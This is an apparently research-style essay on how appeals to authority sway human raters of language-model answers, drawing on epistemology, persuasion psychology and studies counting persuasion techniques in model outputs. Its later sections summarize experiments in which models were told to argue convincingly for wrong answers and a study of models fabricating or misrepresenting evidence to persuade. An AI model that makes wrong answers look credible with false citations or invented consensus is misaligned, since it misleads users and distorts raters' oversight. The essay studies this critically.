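Raters sometimes have good reason to trust an appeal to authority instead of judging the content for themselves. Hardwig's paper is the classic argument for this. He points out that he believes smoking causes lung cancer, and a great many other things, without having the evidence for any of them. He could collect the evidence for some, but life is too short to do it for all. Often he could not follow the evidence if he had it. For example, he says he cannot read the articles that support his belief in relativity.

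Experts also have to rely on claims they can't check. Hardwig describes a physics paper about short-lived particles with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years gathering the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. A rule against believing what you can't check would therefore stop even the authors from believing their own paper.

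His alternative is that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, and that this makes the layperson's belief rational. He concludes that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because a layperson may raise objections but only people with the relevant expertise can judge them. The exceptions he allows mostly concern the expert's character, such as bias, lying, or covering for colleagues.

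Grundmann goes further with the Preemption View, which *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes and criticises. On this view, someone who learns what an authority believes should stop using their own reasoning on the matter as evidence. The paper objects that this framing fits too comfortably with the idea of a natural hierarchy of intelligence. The Preemption View also conflicts with the Bayesian account, where the listener's own judgement stays in the calculation. Suppose a rater has found the faulty step in the p-value answer and gives the answer only a 0.05 chance of being right. With a likelihood ratio of 4.5, "experts agree" should raise that to only 0.19. Under the Preemption View, the rater should set the faulty step aside, provided that the experts really do agree.

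Hardwig also holds that an expert's word gives a layperson evidence that the expert knows what they are talking about, but not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but rejects this view of their testimony. The Bayesian account supports Almassi, since anything that occurs more often when a claim is true than when it is false counts as evidence for it.

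Hardwig's main argument still holds, and it applies to raters. If a rater learned the wrong meaning of a p-value and is judging a correct answer that cites the American Statistical Association, they will judge it more accurately by deferring to the association than by reasoning from memory.

However, the argument supports deference to experts, and a model's report of experts is one step removed. Hardwig says that a chain of appeals must end with someone who has the evidence. A rater who reads "Statisticians agree" relies on the model to report the statisticians accurately, and on the statisticians to have good reasons. The rater can have good reason to trust statisticians without having any reason to trust the model's report of them. Hardwig concedes that false claims to expertise will sometimes mislead even a careful layperson.

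### Which tests a rater can use

Goldman rejects Hardwig's view that a layperson's trust in experts has to be blind. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree. Most are hard to apply to a single answer from a language model.

| What Goldman's novice looks at | With a single model answer |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives, and how each handles the other's | The rater can examine any reasons in the answer, but no opponent replies to them |
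| Whether other experts agree | The rater has to look this up; the answer's own claim of consensus is the thing in doubt |
| Credentials, and ratings by other experts | A persona has none; the rater can check those of a cited source |
| Interests and biases | Approval-based training is a general reason for caution, the same for every answer from that model |
| Past record of being right | One answer shows no record |

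Goldman argues that a novice who can follow an expert's argument may become justified in believing its conclusion directly. A novice who can't follow it can still watch a debate and notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, which is some sign of greater expertise. A single answer includes no debate, and two answers side by side don't either, because they don't respond to each other, so this novice can judge only their style. Goldman mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible sign of mastery but calls it a problematic one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without the knowledge. A language model can also write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

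Knowing about a human expert's bias can be very useful in judging their claims. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader who knows who sponsored a report can adjust how much weight to give its conclusions. A rater who knows that developers trained a model on approval can also give its answers less weight, but must do so equally for right and wrong answers, so this knowledge doesn't help the rater tell them apart.

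A rater with time and access can test a cited source by asking Walton's opinion question, whether the source made the claim, and then his consistency question, whether others agree. For the ASA citation, a rater can answer the first question without training in statistics.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can have. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an expert can assess it today, but on that day anyone there can see whether it was right, and a forecaster who keeps being right earns the trust of people who know no astronomy. He admits that a juror can't collect the witnesses' track records, and a rater with one answer has the same problem. But a developer with thousands of answers to questions whose solutions are known can count how often "experts agree" appears in right answers and in wrong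 ones, and so measure the likelihood ratio that the rater can only guess at.

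## Experiments on credible sources and consensus before language models

For decades before language models existed, psychologists measured how far people follow an authority. In their basic experiment, everyone reads or hears the same message, and the researchers change only the person or institution it is attributed to. Any systematic difference in what people think afterwards comes from the source.

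### One article, two authors

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes a classic experiment with history students at Yale. The students filled in what looked like a national opinion survey, which also asked how trustworthy they found a long list of people and publications. Five days later, one of the experimenters came to the class as a guest lecturer and had them read a booklet of four articles, each with its author or publication named at the end. Each article had two versions that drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts, and either version could be attributed to a trusted or a distrusted source.

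One student might read an article saying that an atomic submarine was feasible, attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while another read the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. About 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. The table gives the share of readers whose opinion moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the share whose opinion moved away from it.

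| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | A medical journal | 22.6% | A mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Building an atomic submarine | Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | A planning board's bulletin | 22.9% | A right-wing columnist | −3.8% |
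| The future of cinemas | *Fortune* | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The overall difference was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the topics of submarines and steel. The gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* on cinemas. The main analysis covered only 61 students, so each topic had about 30 readers per source.

Hovland and Weiss also asked readers whether the facts in an article justified its conclusion, which is close to the question a rater answers. Across all the articles, 58% of readers said yes when the article carried a trusted name, compared with 42% when it carried a distrusted one. Prior opinion also mattered. Among readers who already agreed with the conclusion and saw a trusted name, 72% called it justified, compared with 37% of those who had not agreed and saw a distrusted name.

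The students learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted, answering 82% of factual questions correctly after distrusted sources and 84% after trusted ones. A quiz that checks whether raters read an answer properly would therefore not show whether the answer's source had swayed them.

Every article in Hovland and Weiss's experiment named a source, so the results can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so. They attributed the difference mainly to people rejecting the distrusted sources. Approval lift, by contrast, is measured against a baseline with no appeal. Adding "experts agree" to an unsigned answer is a much smaller change than replacing *Pravda* with Oppenheimer, and would probably have a smaller effect.

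### Four weeks later

When the students answered the same questions four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. The net changes were now about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones, so trusted sources were no longer more persuasive. Psychologists call a delayed rise in persuasion a "sleeper effect".

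Hovland and Weiss suggested that people remember what an article said but stop connecting it with its source unless something reminds them. More than half of the students could still name the distrusted sources when asked, so forgetting who wrote the article does not seem to fully explain the result.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the results of the available experiments. After messages from credible sources, persuasion declined by about 0.21 standard deviations between the first measurement and the later one. After messages that came with a reason for doubt, such as an unreliable source or a note saying that the conclusion was false, persuasion rose by about 0.08. This delayed rise was larger when the reason for doubt came after the message, when both the arguments and the doubt had strongly influenced people at first, and when people were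 able and motivated to think about the message. Kumkale and Albarracín also describe a series of 17 experiments in which the rise appeared mostly when people learned about the source last. The researchers who ran the series proposed that whatever people learn first influences them for longer.

A rater usually judges an answer right after reading it, when the source has the most influence. The rater's opinion may return toward what it was over the following weeks, but the rating stays in the training data. The findings also suggest that if a user is convinced by a wrong answer and only later learns that its citation is false, the user may become somewhat more inclined to believe the answer as the effect of the correction fades.

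### Two routes to persuasion

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists tried to explain why the source of a message mattered a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others. An influential answer was that people can change their minds by two routes. They take the central route, thinking through the arguments, when they are motivated and able to evaluate them. Otherwise, they take the peripheral route, relying on a cue that takes little thought, such as the speaker's expertise.

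Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this with 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recording which argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

- **Personal involvement.** Half of the students heard that changes might take effect the following year, and half that they would come in ten years, long after these students had left.
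- **Source expertise.** The recording was supposedly based on a report by either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school.
- **Argument strength.** The strong version gave statistics and other data, for example that such exams had reversed falling test scores elsewhere. The weak version relied more on quotations, opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions made eight arguments.

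Afterwards the students gave their own opinion of the exam. The table shows their average attitudes on a standardised scale, where higher numbers are more favourable. A separate group who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| High involvement, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.20 |
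| Low involvement, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| Low involvement, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 | 0.89 |

Among students who expected to take the exam themselves, strong arguments raised attitudes by more than a point over weak ones with either source, and the source's expertise made little difference. Among students who would never take it, expertise raised attitudes by 0.7 points on average and strong arguments by only about 0.3. In this second group, weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission produced more favorable attitudes than strong arguments from the high school class, although the difference was not significant.

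The experiment supports one half of the theory better than the other. Involvement clearly changed the effect of the arguments, but its influence on the effect of expertise only just reached statistical significance, and each of the eight groups had about 18 students. An earlier experiment by Chaiken (1980) had similar results. Readers with little at stake were swayed by how likeable the writer was, while those with more at stake were swayed by whether the text gave six arguments or two. However, Petty and colleagues observe that a reader can count arguments without evaluating them. A long list of reasons may therefore work as a cue too.

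Arguments can also change how expert a speaker seems. On an 11-point scale, the Missouri students rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Attributing the arguments to the Carnegie Commission rather than the high school class made a smaller difference, 6.8 against 5.7. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* argues that people sometimes judge expertise from the quality of the arguments, then rely on that impression to form their opinion, and that the 1981 results fit this account. If so, a model could gain some of the benefit of a credential by writing as experts do, without claiming to be an expert.

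Some psychologists doubt that there are two routes to persuasion. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, treat credentials and arguments as different kinds of evidence that people process in the same way. This is closer to the Bayesian account in the previous section, where a source's expertise is a legitimate reason to change one's mind. In both the single-route and two-route accounts, a hurried reader may rely on a credential because it is easier to use, but only the two-route account treats this as a separate way of thinking.

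### When careful readers are influenced too

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, found that whether raters can avoid the influence of authority by reading carefully depends on the text. They gave people a message with strong, weak or ambiguous arguments from a source of high or low credibility, and led some of them to think the task was important. When the task seemed unimportant, credibility alone determined attitudes.

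When the task seemed important, people evaluated the arguments. But if the arguments were ambiguous, the source's credibility still influenced their attitudes, partly by changing what they thought of the arguments. Chaiken and Maheswaran conclude that a simple cue can bias careful thinking when the evidence is unclear. *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) reports that when arguments were ambiguous, a credible source influenced people in a sad mood more than people in a happy one, and biased their thoughts about the message.

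Raters find this kind of influence harder to notice than skipping the arguments. Someone who reads "According to the American Statistical Association" before a muddled argument about p-values may go through the argument line by line and find it sound. If a developer asked why, the rater could give several reasons without mentioning the association. Raters' written explanations therefore don't reliably show whether an appeal to authority worked.

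Ambiguity also depends on the reader. A statistician can see that an argument treats the probability of the data as the probability of the hypothesis, but someone without training may see two plausible sentences and be unable to tell whether the second follows from the first.

### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, combined studies that varied the source of a message. Among those with significant results, changing the source explained 9% of the variation in persuasion on average. Changing whether the source was an expert had the largest effect, explaining 16%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4.

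Those averages are probably too high, because they leave out studies that found nothing significant. In an experiment comparing two groups of 18 people, for example, the result reaches the usual 5% significance threshold only if the source explains at least 11% of the variation in that sample. If the source truly explained 5% of the variation, every such experiment that passed the threshold would overestimate its effect. The 16% figure is therefore less reliable as a measure of how much an expert's name adds than as evidence that expertise matters more than other features of a source.

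*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and found that highly credible sources generally persuade people more than less credible ones, but that under some conditions high credibility makes a source less persuasive. It groups the factors that change credibility's effect into features of the source, message, channel, receiver and destination.

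In the Missouri experiment, attributing strong arguments to the Carnegie Commission made them little more persuasive to students who had a stake in the outcome. If readers find a credential unnecessary, it may not make an answer more persuasive.

Later research also measured reactions other than changes of opinion. *The effect of characteristics of source credibility on consumer behaviour* (Ismagilova, Slade and colleagues, 2019) combined 20 papers on online reviews and other word of mouth. A source's expertise, trustworthiness and similarity to the reader all affected how useful and credible people found its information. Approving a language model's answer is more like finding a review useful than like changing one's opinion of an exam.

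### Agreement among other people

A writer who says "statisticians agree" is asking the reader to follow a group rather than one expert. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied group influence with a task that had an obvious right answer. A participant sat among several other people and said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The others were secretly working with Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone almost never made mistakes, but many participants repeated the group's error at least once. Participants repeated the error much less often when one other person gave the right answer.

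Some of Asch's participants doubted their own eyes, while others knew the group was wrong but didn't want to stand out. Only the first reaction has a clear equivalent for a rater who works alone. A phrase like "statisticians agree" in an answer can suggest that many people hold a view, but it can't cause the same embarrassment, because no statistician is there to hear the rater disagree. Asch's results therefore probably overstate how much the phrase would sway a rater who can see that an answer is wrong.

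The effect of the ally is easier to apply. When a rater compares two answers, a second answer that contradicts the first is similar to an ally because it shows that the claim can be disputed. A rater who sees one answer at a time doesn't see that disagreement.

Research on public opinion about science has tested claims of consensus that are more like those models make. Researchers tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, hoping to persuade them that it is true. They then ask people what share of scientists they think agree and what they themselves believe about the climate. Such messages generally change people's estimates of the agreement much more than their own beliefs about the climate.

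The gap is easy to understand because anyone who has just read a figure for scientific agreement can repeat it, even if they distrust scientists. To change their belief, readers must also accept the report and think that the scientists' agreement is good evidence. Those who already believed the fact can't become much more convinced.

A study of model answers could easily confuse raters' estimates of consensus with their approval of an answer. Suppose that "Statisticians agree" raises raters' average estimate of how many statisticians accept the false p-value answer from 50% to 80%, but raises approval of the answer only from 40% to 43%, an approval lift of 3 points. However, claims of consensus might change beliefs more on obscure technical questions than on famous controversies, because many people hold firm views about climate change and few hold firm views about p-values.

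### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish between descriptive norms (what people usually do) and injunctive norms (what people approve of). For example, "Most researchers read a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance" states a descriptive norm, and "Researchers should not read it that way" states an injunctive one. Learning about either kind of norm can change what people do, and the two can encourage opposite behaviour. A complaint on a sign about how many visitors drop litter expresses disapproval, but visitors also learn from it that littering is common.

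"This is the standard interpretation" can mean both that most people use the interpretation and that it is the recommended one. This ambiguity probably makes a wrong answer more convincing, because readers can mistake a common error for a recommended method. An experiment could separate the two meanings by comparing "Most researchers do this" with "Professional guidelines recommend this", keeping the rest of the answer the same.

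Research on social norms is weaker evidence about raters than research on credible sources, because it mostly measures behaviour such as littering or saving energy. People may copy their neighbours to fit in or save effort, without concluding that their neighbours are right.

### What the experiments predict for raters

Petty and colleagues expect people to rely more on peripheral cues when they are less motivated or less able to think about a message. They list distraction, how much a person generally likes effortful thought, and how many people share responsibility for evaluating the message as factors. Many raters work in conditions that should make them rely more on these cues. They will probably never use the answer they are judging, they may know that other raters will see it too, and they may have only a few minutes for a subject they never studied.

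Raters short of time or motivation are likely to give more weight to an appeal to authority and less to the reasons in the answer. In the 1981 experiment, among students with little at stake, strong arguments beat weak ones by 0.52 points when the source was a high school class, but by only 0.15 when it was the Carnegie Commission, because the expert source helped the weak arguments more. Among students with more at stake, the gaps were 1.19 and 1.02. If wrong answers tend to have weaker arguments, an appeal should therefore produce a larger lift for wrong answers than for right ones when raters are in a hurry. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment found no significant interaction between expertise and argument strength.

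Better pay, more time and a reminder that the task matters could all motivate raters, but they don't supply knowledge a rater lacks, such as statistics. The 1994 results suggest that an appeal to authority will still influence conscientious lay raters when they can't tell whether an argument works. Credibility should matter most for people who have no view of their own and can't form one from the text. More time should help most when a rater can use it to check something, for example by opening a cited source.

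Expert raters should be less affected on questions in their field, since they can follow the arguments and often already know the answer. This advantage should shrink when they are rushed or bored, or when the question is at the edge of what they know.

Feedback should help raters adjust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on human advisers and reports that people rely more on advisers who have been accurate in the past. A rater who never learns which answers were right has much less chance to discover that "experts agree" is a poor guide.

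### Two limits on applying these results

Most of these experiments measured attitudes rather than judgements of correctness. Whether students should have to take an exam is a policy question, and a student who defers to the Carnegie Commission about it hasn't made an error. The Yale articles dealt with some factual questions, but Hovland and Weiss combined the versions that reached opposite conclusions, so their figures can't show whether a trusted name helped true conclusions as much as false ones. Asch's task had right answers but no experts or arguments. None of these experiments provides the four approval rates needed to compare the lift for right answers with the lift for wrong ones.

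The researchers also usually supplied the credentials. The Missouri students learned about the Carnegie Commission from background material that seemed to come from their university, and had little reason to doubt it. When a model writes "As a biostatistician", the only evidence for the credential is the answer it is supposed to support. Readers who notice this may ignore the claim or trust the answer less, while others may respond as the Missouri students did. A fluent, well-argued answer could make those readers more likely to believe the credential, just as strong arguments made the speaker in the recording seem better qualified.

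## How often models make these appeals

These findings matter more for language models if the models often appeal to authority. The few published counts are low. In the most direct one, from 2024, at most 5% of the explanations that models wrote to defend wrong answers contained an appeal to authority. But those explanations were short and mostly about everyday matters, and a language model did the counting. Other researchers use categories that leave out common kinds of appeal or put them under another name.

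### A list of forty techniques

Several studies label model-written text using a list of 40 persuasion techniques from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng et al., 2024), a paper about persuading models to break their own rules. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) reprints the definitions with some changes and replaces one technique, exploiting weakness, with three narrower ones, for a total of 42. It classes 31 of these as "aligned", meaning acceptable, and the rest, such as threats and false promises, as "misaligned".

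Five of the techniques bear on appeals to authority.

| Technique | Definition in Wei and colleagues' version | Counterpart in social psychology | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert endorsement | Citing specialists in the subject | Source expertise, as with the Carnegie Commission | Aligned |
| Authority endorsement | Citing trustworthy sources that are not specialists, such as major news outlets | Source trustworthiness, as in the Yale experiment | Aligned |
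| Social proof | Pointing to what most people do or believe | Descriptive norms; Asch's unanimous groups | Aligned |
| Injunctive norm | Pointing to what society, or a group such as family or friends, expects of someone | Injunctive norms | Aligned |
| Misrepresentation | Distorting a real item of evidence | No close counterpart | Misaligned |

Misrepresentation has no close counterpart in the psychologists' work because they studied how a source's name affects an audience, whether or not the source actually made the claim. The definition in the table is also narrower than the word suggests, because Wei and colleagues wrote it for a game in which a model plays the prosecutor in a historical London trial and argues from a fixed list of evidence.

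No technique on the list covers references to standard practice, so labellers might disagree about a sentence like "This is the standard interpretation in published research." Because "standard" can mean either common or recommended, one labeller might call it social proof and another an injunctive norm, although the definition of an injunctive norm concerns what a group expects of a particular person. Others might read "published research" as meaning experts and choose expert endorsement, or leave the sentence unlabelled. A set of answers could therefore contain many references to standard practice without the counts showing it.

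An expert persona, as when a model writes "As a biostatistician", is just as hard to classify. Wei and colleagues added a technique called authority impersonation, but they define it as speaking for an official body that can give the audience orders, such as a court, and a model posing as a biostatistician isn't doing that.

This list treats citing an expert as acceptable, whether or not the citation is true. The false p-value answer that cites the American Statistical Association would count as expert endorsement, and a labeller would have to notice separately that the association said the opposite. Wei and colleagues can catch such errors in their trials because their labelling model is given the full list of evidence, which an ordinary question about statistics doesn't come with. Even with that list, the model couldn't reliably spot fabricated evidence when asked to, so they made it compare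 the prosecutor's claims with the numbered items.

Computer science PhD students also reviewed the labelling model's labels for 30 games. They agreed with 95% of the labels, and Cohen's kappa was 0.81, well above the 0.56 that Fettach and De Bie's annotators reached for authority bias in news articles. But the students reviewed only the labels for misaligned techniques, so the result doesn't show whether the labels for expert endorsement or authority endorsement are accurate. Seeing the model's labels first may also have made the students more likely to agree with them.

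### Models told to defend wrong answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues counted appeals to authority in explanations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and an early version of Claude, all long since superseded. They gave each model questions and wrong answers to defend. For 500 commonsense questions, they chose a "second-best" answer that they considered only slightly worse than the right one. In one, the options for what the government sometimes has too much of were Canada, trouble, city, control and water, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had to argue for "trouble". Other questions were about whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither, and the models defended "neither" when it was wrong.

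The models were instructed to convince an audience that the wrong answer was definitely correct. For the commonsense questions, they could use at most three sentences to support the answer and could not admit that another option was possible.

GPT-4 Turbo then read the explanations alongside descriptions of ten strategies and listed every strategy it found. The table gives the lowest and highest counts per 100 explanations across the three models.

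| Strategy | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing the question | 48–57 | 92–95 |
| Selective evidence | 67–79 | 43–67 |
| Presenting the answer as better than its rivals | 79–90 | 20–37 |
| Confidence manipulation | 38–65 | 62–78 |
| Appeal to authority | 3–5 | 0–4 |

If those explanations were a random sample, a count of 5 in 100 means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A bigger problem is that the labelling instructions say confidence manipulation can involve assertive language or citing sources, real or invented, so an explanation that cites a source could count as confidence manipulation rather than as an appeal to authority. Most of the confidence labels probably come from words like "definitely" and "clearly", which the prompts encouraged, but the counts don't separate assertive language from cited sources.

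Ajwani and colleagues repeated the labelling with Zeng's 40 techniques and again found few appeals: 0 to 3 expert endorsements, 0 to 4 authority endorsements and 0 to 5 cases of social proof per 100 explanations. These low counts deserve some doubt, because GPT-4 Turbo, which did the labelling, seems to have applied another label wrongly. It found "encouragement", which means raising someone's confidence in their own abilities, in 40 to 72 of every 100 explanations about sentence pairs. These explanations argue about whether one sentence implies another, such as two sentences about boys throwing pebbles into water, and it is hard to see how they would encourage anyone.

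The explanations made wrong answers more convincing. Three American crowdworkers per explanation rated the wrong answers to the commonsense questions 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading it. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. All three increases were statistically significant. However, the crowdworkers agreed poorly with each other, and the averages before any explanation differed between the models by up to 0.78, more than any of the increases, although the questions and answers appear to have been the same.

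If the labels are roughly right, appeals to authority can't explain most of GPT-4's increase of 0.57 points. If 5% of its explanations contained an appeal, and each appeal raised a rating by the maximum of 4 points, the average would rise by only 0.2 points. A model can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing with hardly any appeals to authority. Ajwani and colleagues didn't measure how much an appeal adds to a rating.

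### Conversations with no instruction to persuade

A model may write differently when someone just wants advice. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations to find out which persuasion techniques models use without being told to. The researchers turned 40 popular Reddit posts, from forums on marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations, into opening questions. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, and the replies came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. The researchers gave these models minimal instructions in one condition and told them to be persuasive in the other.

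Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the replies with Zeng's techniques. Of 7,657 replies written with minimal instructions, all but three contained at least one technique. Logical appeal appeared in 68.9% and framing (stressing the good or bad side of something) in 34.3%. The researchers also labelled 372 highly upvoted Reddit comments on the same posts. Only 63.4% of those contained any technique, and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. The commenters relied more than the models on negative emotions and personal testimony.

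The labelling instructions give a plain explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as an example of a logical appeal. By that standard, most helpful answers would contain one, so these figures don't mean that models are constantly trying to win people over. When the models were instructed to be persuasive, logical appeals rose only to 77.4%.

Poungpeth and colleagues give no rate for expert endorsement or authority endorsement in their text or appendix. Neither was among the six most common techniques, which included encouragement at 19.6% of replies, so each appeared in at most 19.6%. Appeals to experts could therefore be almost absent, or several times as common as Ajwani and colleagues found.

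The labelling instructions probably made appeals to authority look rarer than they were. They set a limit of three prominent techniques per reply, so a passing "doctors recommend" could go unlabelled if the reasoning and tone of the rest of the reply stood out more. In one of the worked examples, a reply about quitting smoking describes its suggestions as "backed by science and real-world experience". The sample answer labels the reply only as a logical appeal, although it had room for two more labels. The example therefore showed the labelling model a vague appeal to authority left unlabelled.

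Appeals may also be labeled as something else. In their introduction, Poungpeth and colleagues describe a model reply containing the phrase "According to a recent survey", followed by a percentage, and they call this evidence-based persuasion. The percentage is evidence, but a reader has to trust a survey that isn't named.

Two annotators also labelled 53 of the models' replies by hand. Their kappa was 0.85 over all decisions together, but 0.60 when averaged across techniques. Common techniques dominate the first figure, so the difference suggests that the annotators agreed less about rare ones. For the Reddit comments, both figures were about 0.91. If 3% of the models' replies appeal to an expert, a sample of 53 will contain only one or two of them, far too few to show whether people can agree on them.

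Gemini's labels were even less reliable. The researchers counted a label as correct if either annotator had used it, but Gemini's precision was still only 58.3%, so as many as four in ten of its labels may have matched neither annotator's.

### "Credible sources" and "experts say"

Some labels seem to refer to appeals to authority but cover something else. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied conversations in which a model tried, with some success, to talk people out of conspiracy theories about two recent political shootings. They coded each of the model's sentences for seven strategies. One of these, "credible sources", covers sentences that direct attention to how reliable a source is or whether others corroborate it. In their example, the model tells someone to "cross-reference information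 with trusted sources".

Sentences about credible sources advise the reader to check a claim, whereas an appeal to authority offers a reason to accept one. A sentence saying that the FBI had found no evidence of a plot would fit better under the category for facts and evidence. The share of sentences about credible sources was 6.2 percentage points higher in conversations about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, when few facts were available, than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. This difference is not evidence of a rise in appeals to authority.

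GPT-4o did the coding, and Costello and colleagues compared its labels for 300 sentences with the majority vote of 9 to 11 human coders. Agreement was 91.75%, with a kappa of 0.62. The percentage is much higher than the kappa because each strategy is absent from most sentences, so two coders who mostly answer "no" will usually agree by chance. If both figures describe the same decisions, chance alone would produce about 78% agreement. The kappa covers all seven strategies together, so agreement on credible sources could be higher or lower.

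None of these researchers counted vague phrases such as "experts say" or "studies show". The closest evidence comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which reports that essays written with a model's help cite expert opinion, while essays by people working alone rarely do. Heavy users of the models also relied on expert opinion and statistics more often than people who wrote without a model. Here too, a language model sorted the arguments, and the category that covers expert opinion doesn't distinguish a named economist from anonymous "experts".

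Models can also suggest a consensus through the way they cite named sources. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared sentences citing other work in scientific papers with replacements written by six models. In the human originals, 21.3% of citations were supporting and 19.3% contrasting, while the rest only mentioned the other work. Five of the six models wrote a larger share of supporting citations, up to 40.6%, and all six wrote a smaller share of contrasting ones, down to 10.7%. Readers of the models' versions would probably think scientists agreed more than the original papers suggested, and a search for "experts agree" would not detect this implied consensus.

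### Why the counts are low

Ajwani and colleagues mostly asked questions that an authority could do little to settle, such as whether governments have too much trouble. Questions about drug doses are different because doctors can cite guidelines and specialists. The essays suggest that models appeal to experts when the writing task gives them an opportunity. The instruction to sound certain in at most three sentences probably also encouraged models to assert claims rather than cite sources.

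A model asked to defend a wrong answer may also use different phrases from one that makes a mistake. A model trained on texts that misread p-values may have learned the phrases that go with the misreading, such as "the standard interpretation". Presumably few texts argue that "trouble" is what governments have too much of, so a model defending that answer has no ready-made appeal to repeat. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to treat instructed defences as a sample of ordinary errors.

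The unit of counting makes a difference too. Ajwani and colleagues counted explanations, Poungpeth and colleagues counted replies, Costello and colleagues counted sentences, and Wei and colleagues counted whole games of three rounds each. Suppose that 2% of sentences contain an appeal to authority and that the appeals are scattered at random. The share of 20-sentence answers with at least one appeal is then

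1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

So an appeal could be rare per sentence and still appear in a third of answers.

A labelling model's errors can push the count of a rare technique in either direction. If it catches a share s of the real appeals and wrongly marks a share f of the answers that have none, then

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

and therefore

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

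Suppose a labelling model marks 5% of answers as containing an appeal to authority. If it detects half of the real appeals and wrongly marks 1% of the other answers, the true rate is about 8%. If it detects 90% and wrongly marks 4%, the true rate is about 1%. Correcting the published counts would require knowing both the detection rate and the false positive rate for appeals to authority specifically, which overall agreement figures don't provide.

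The low counts therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that GPT-4 and similar models seldom cited authorities when told to defend, in a few sentences, wrong answers to everyday questions. They are weak evidence about what a current model writes when it gets a medical question wrong.

### What a count in medicine, law or software would need

A useful count would use real questions from professionals or their clients, and answers that models write without being told to persuade. Someone would also have to establish which answers are right, because a likelihood ratio for a phrase such as "guidelines recommend" compares how often it appears in right and wrong answers.

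Comparing how often these appeals appear in right and wrong answers would require a large sample. Suppose 5% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones contain a certain kind of appeal. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 430 right answers and 430 wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, they would have to collect roughly 4,300 answers to get enough wrong ones.

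Each form of appeal should have its own yes-or-no question, so that an answer can receive any number of labels. Wei and colleagues already ask their labelling model about one technique at a time. References to standard practice would need their own category, and unnamed sources should be separate from named ones. Another label should record whether the appeal is true, which requires someone to read the cited source or, for a claim like "most surgeons do this", find out what surgeons do.

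The three fields would also need somewhat different codebooks. In law, a higher court's ruling can make an answer correct, since lower courts may have to follow it, so it would be wrong to treat every cited case as a substitute for reasons. A claim about what most lawyers do is much closer to an ordinary reference to standard practice. In medicine, "standard of care" may refer to a published guideline or to what doctors usually do, and annotators would have to record which meaning applies or that the answer leaves it unclear. In software, running tests can show whether code works, but not whether "best practice" accurately describes what experienced programmers do.

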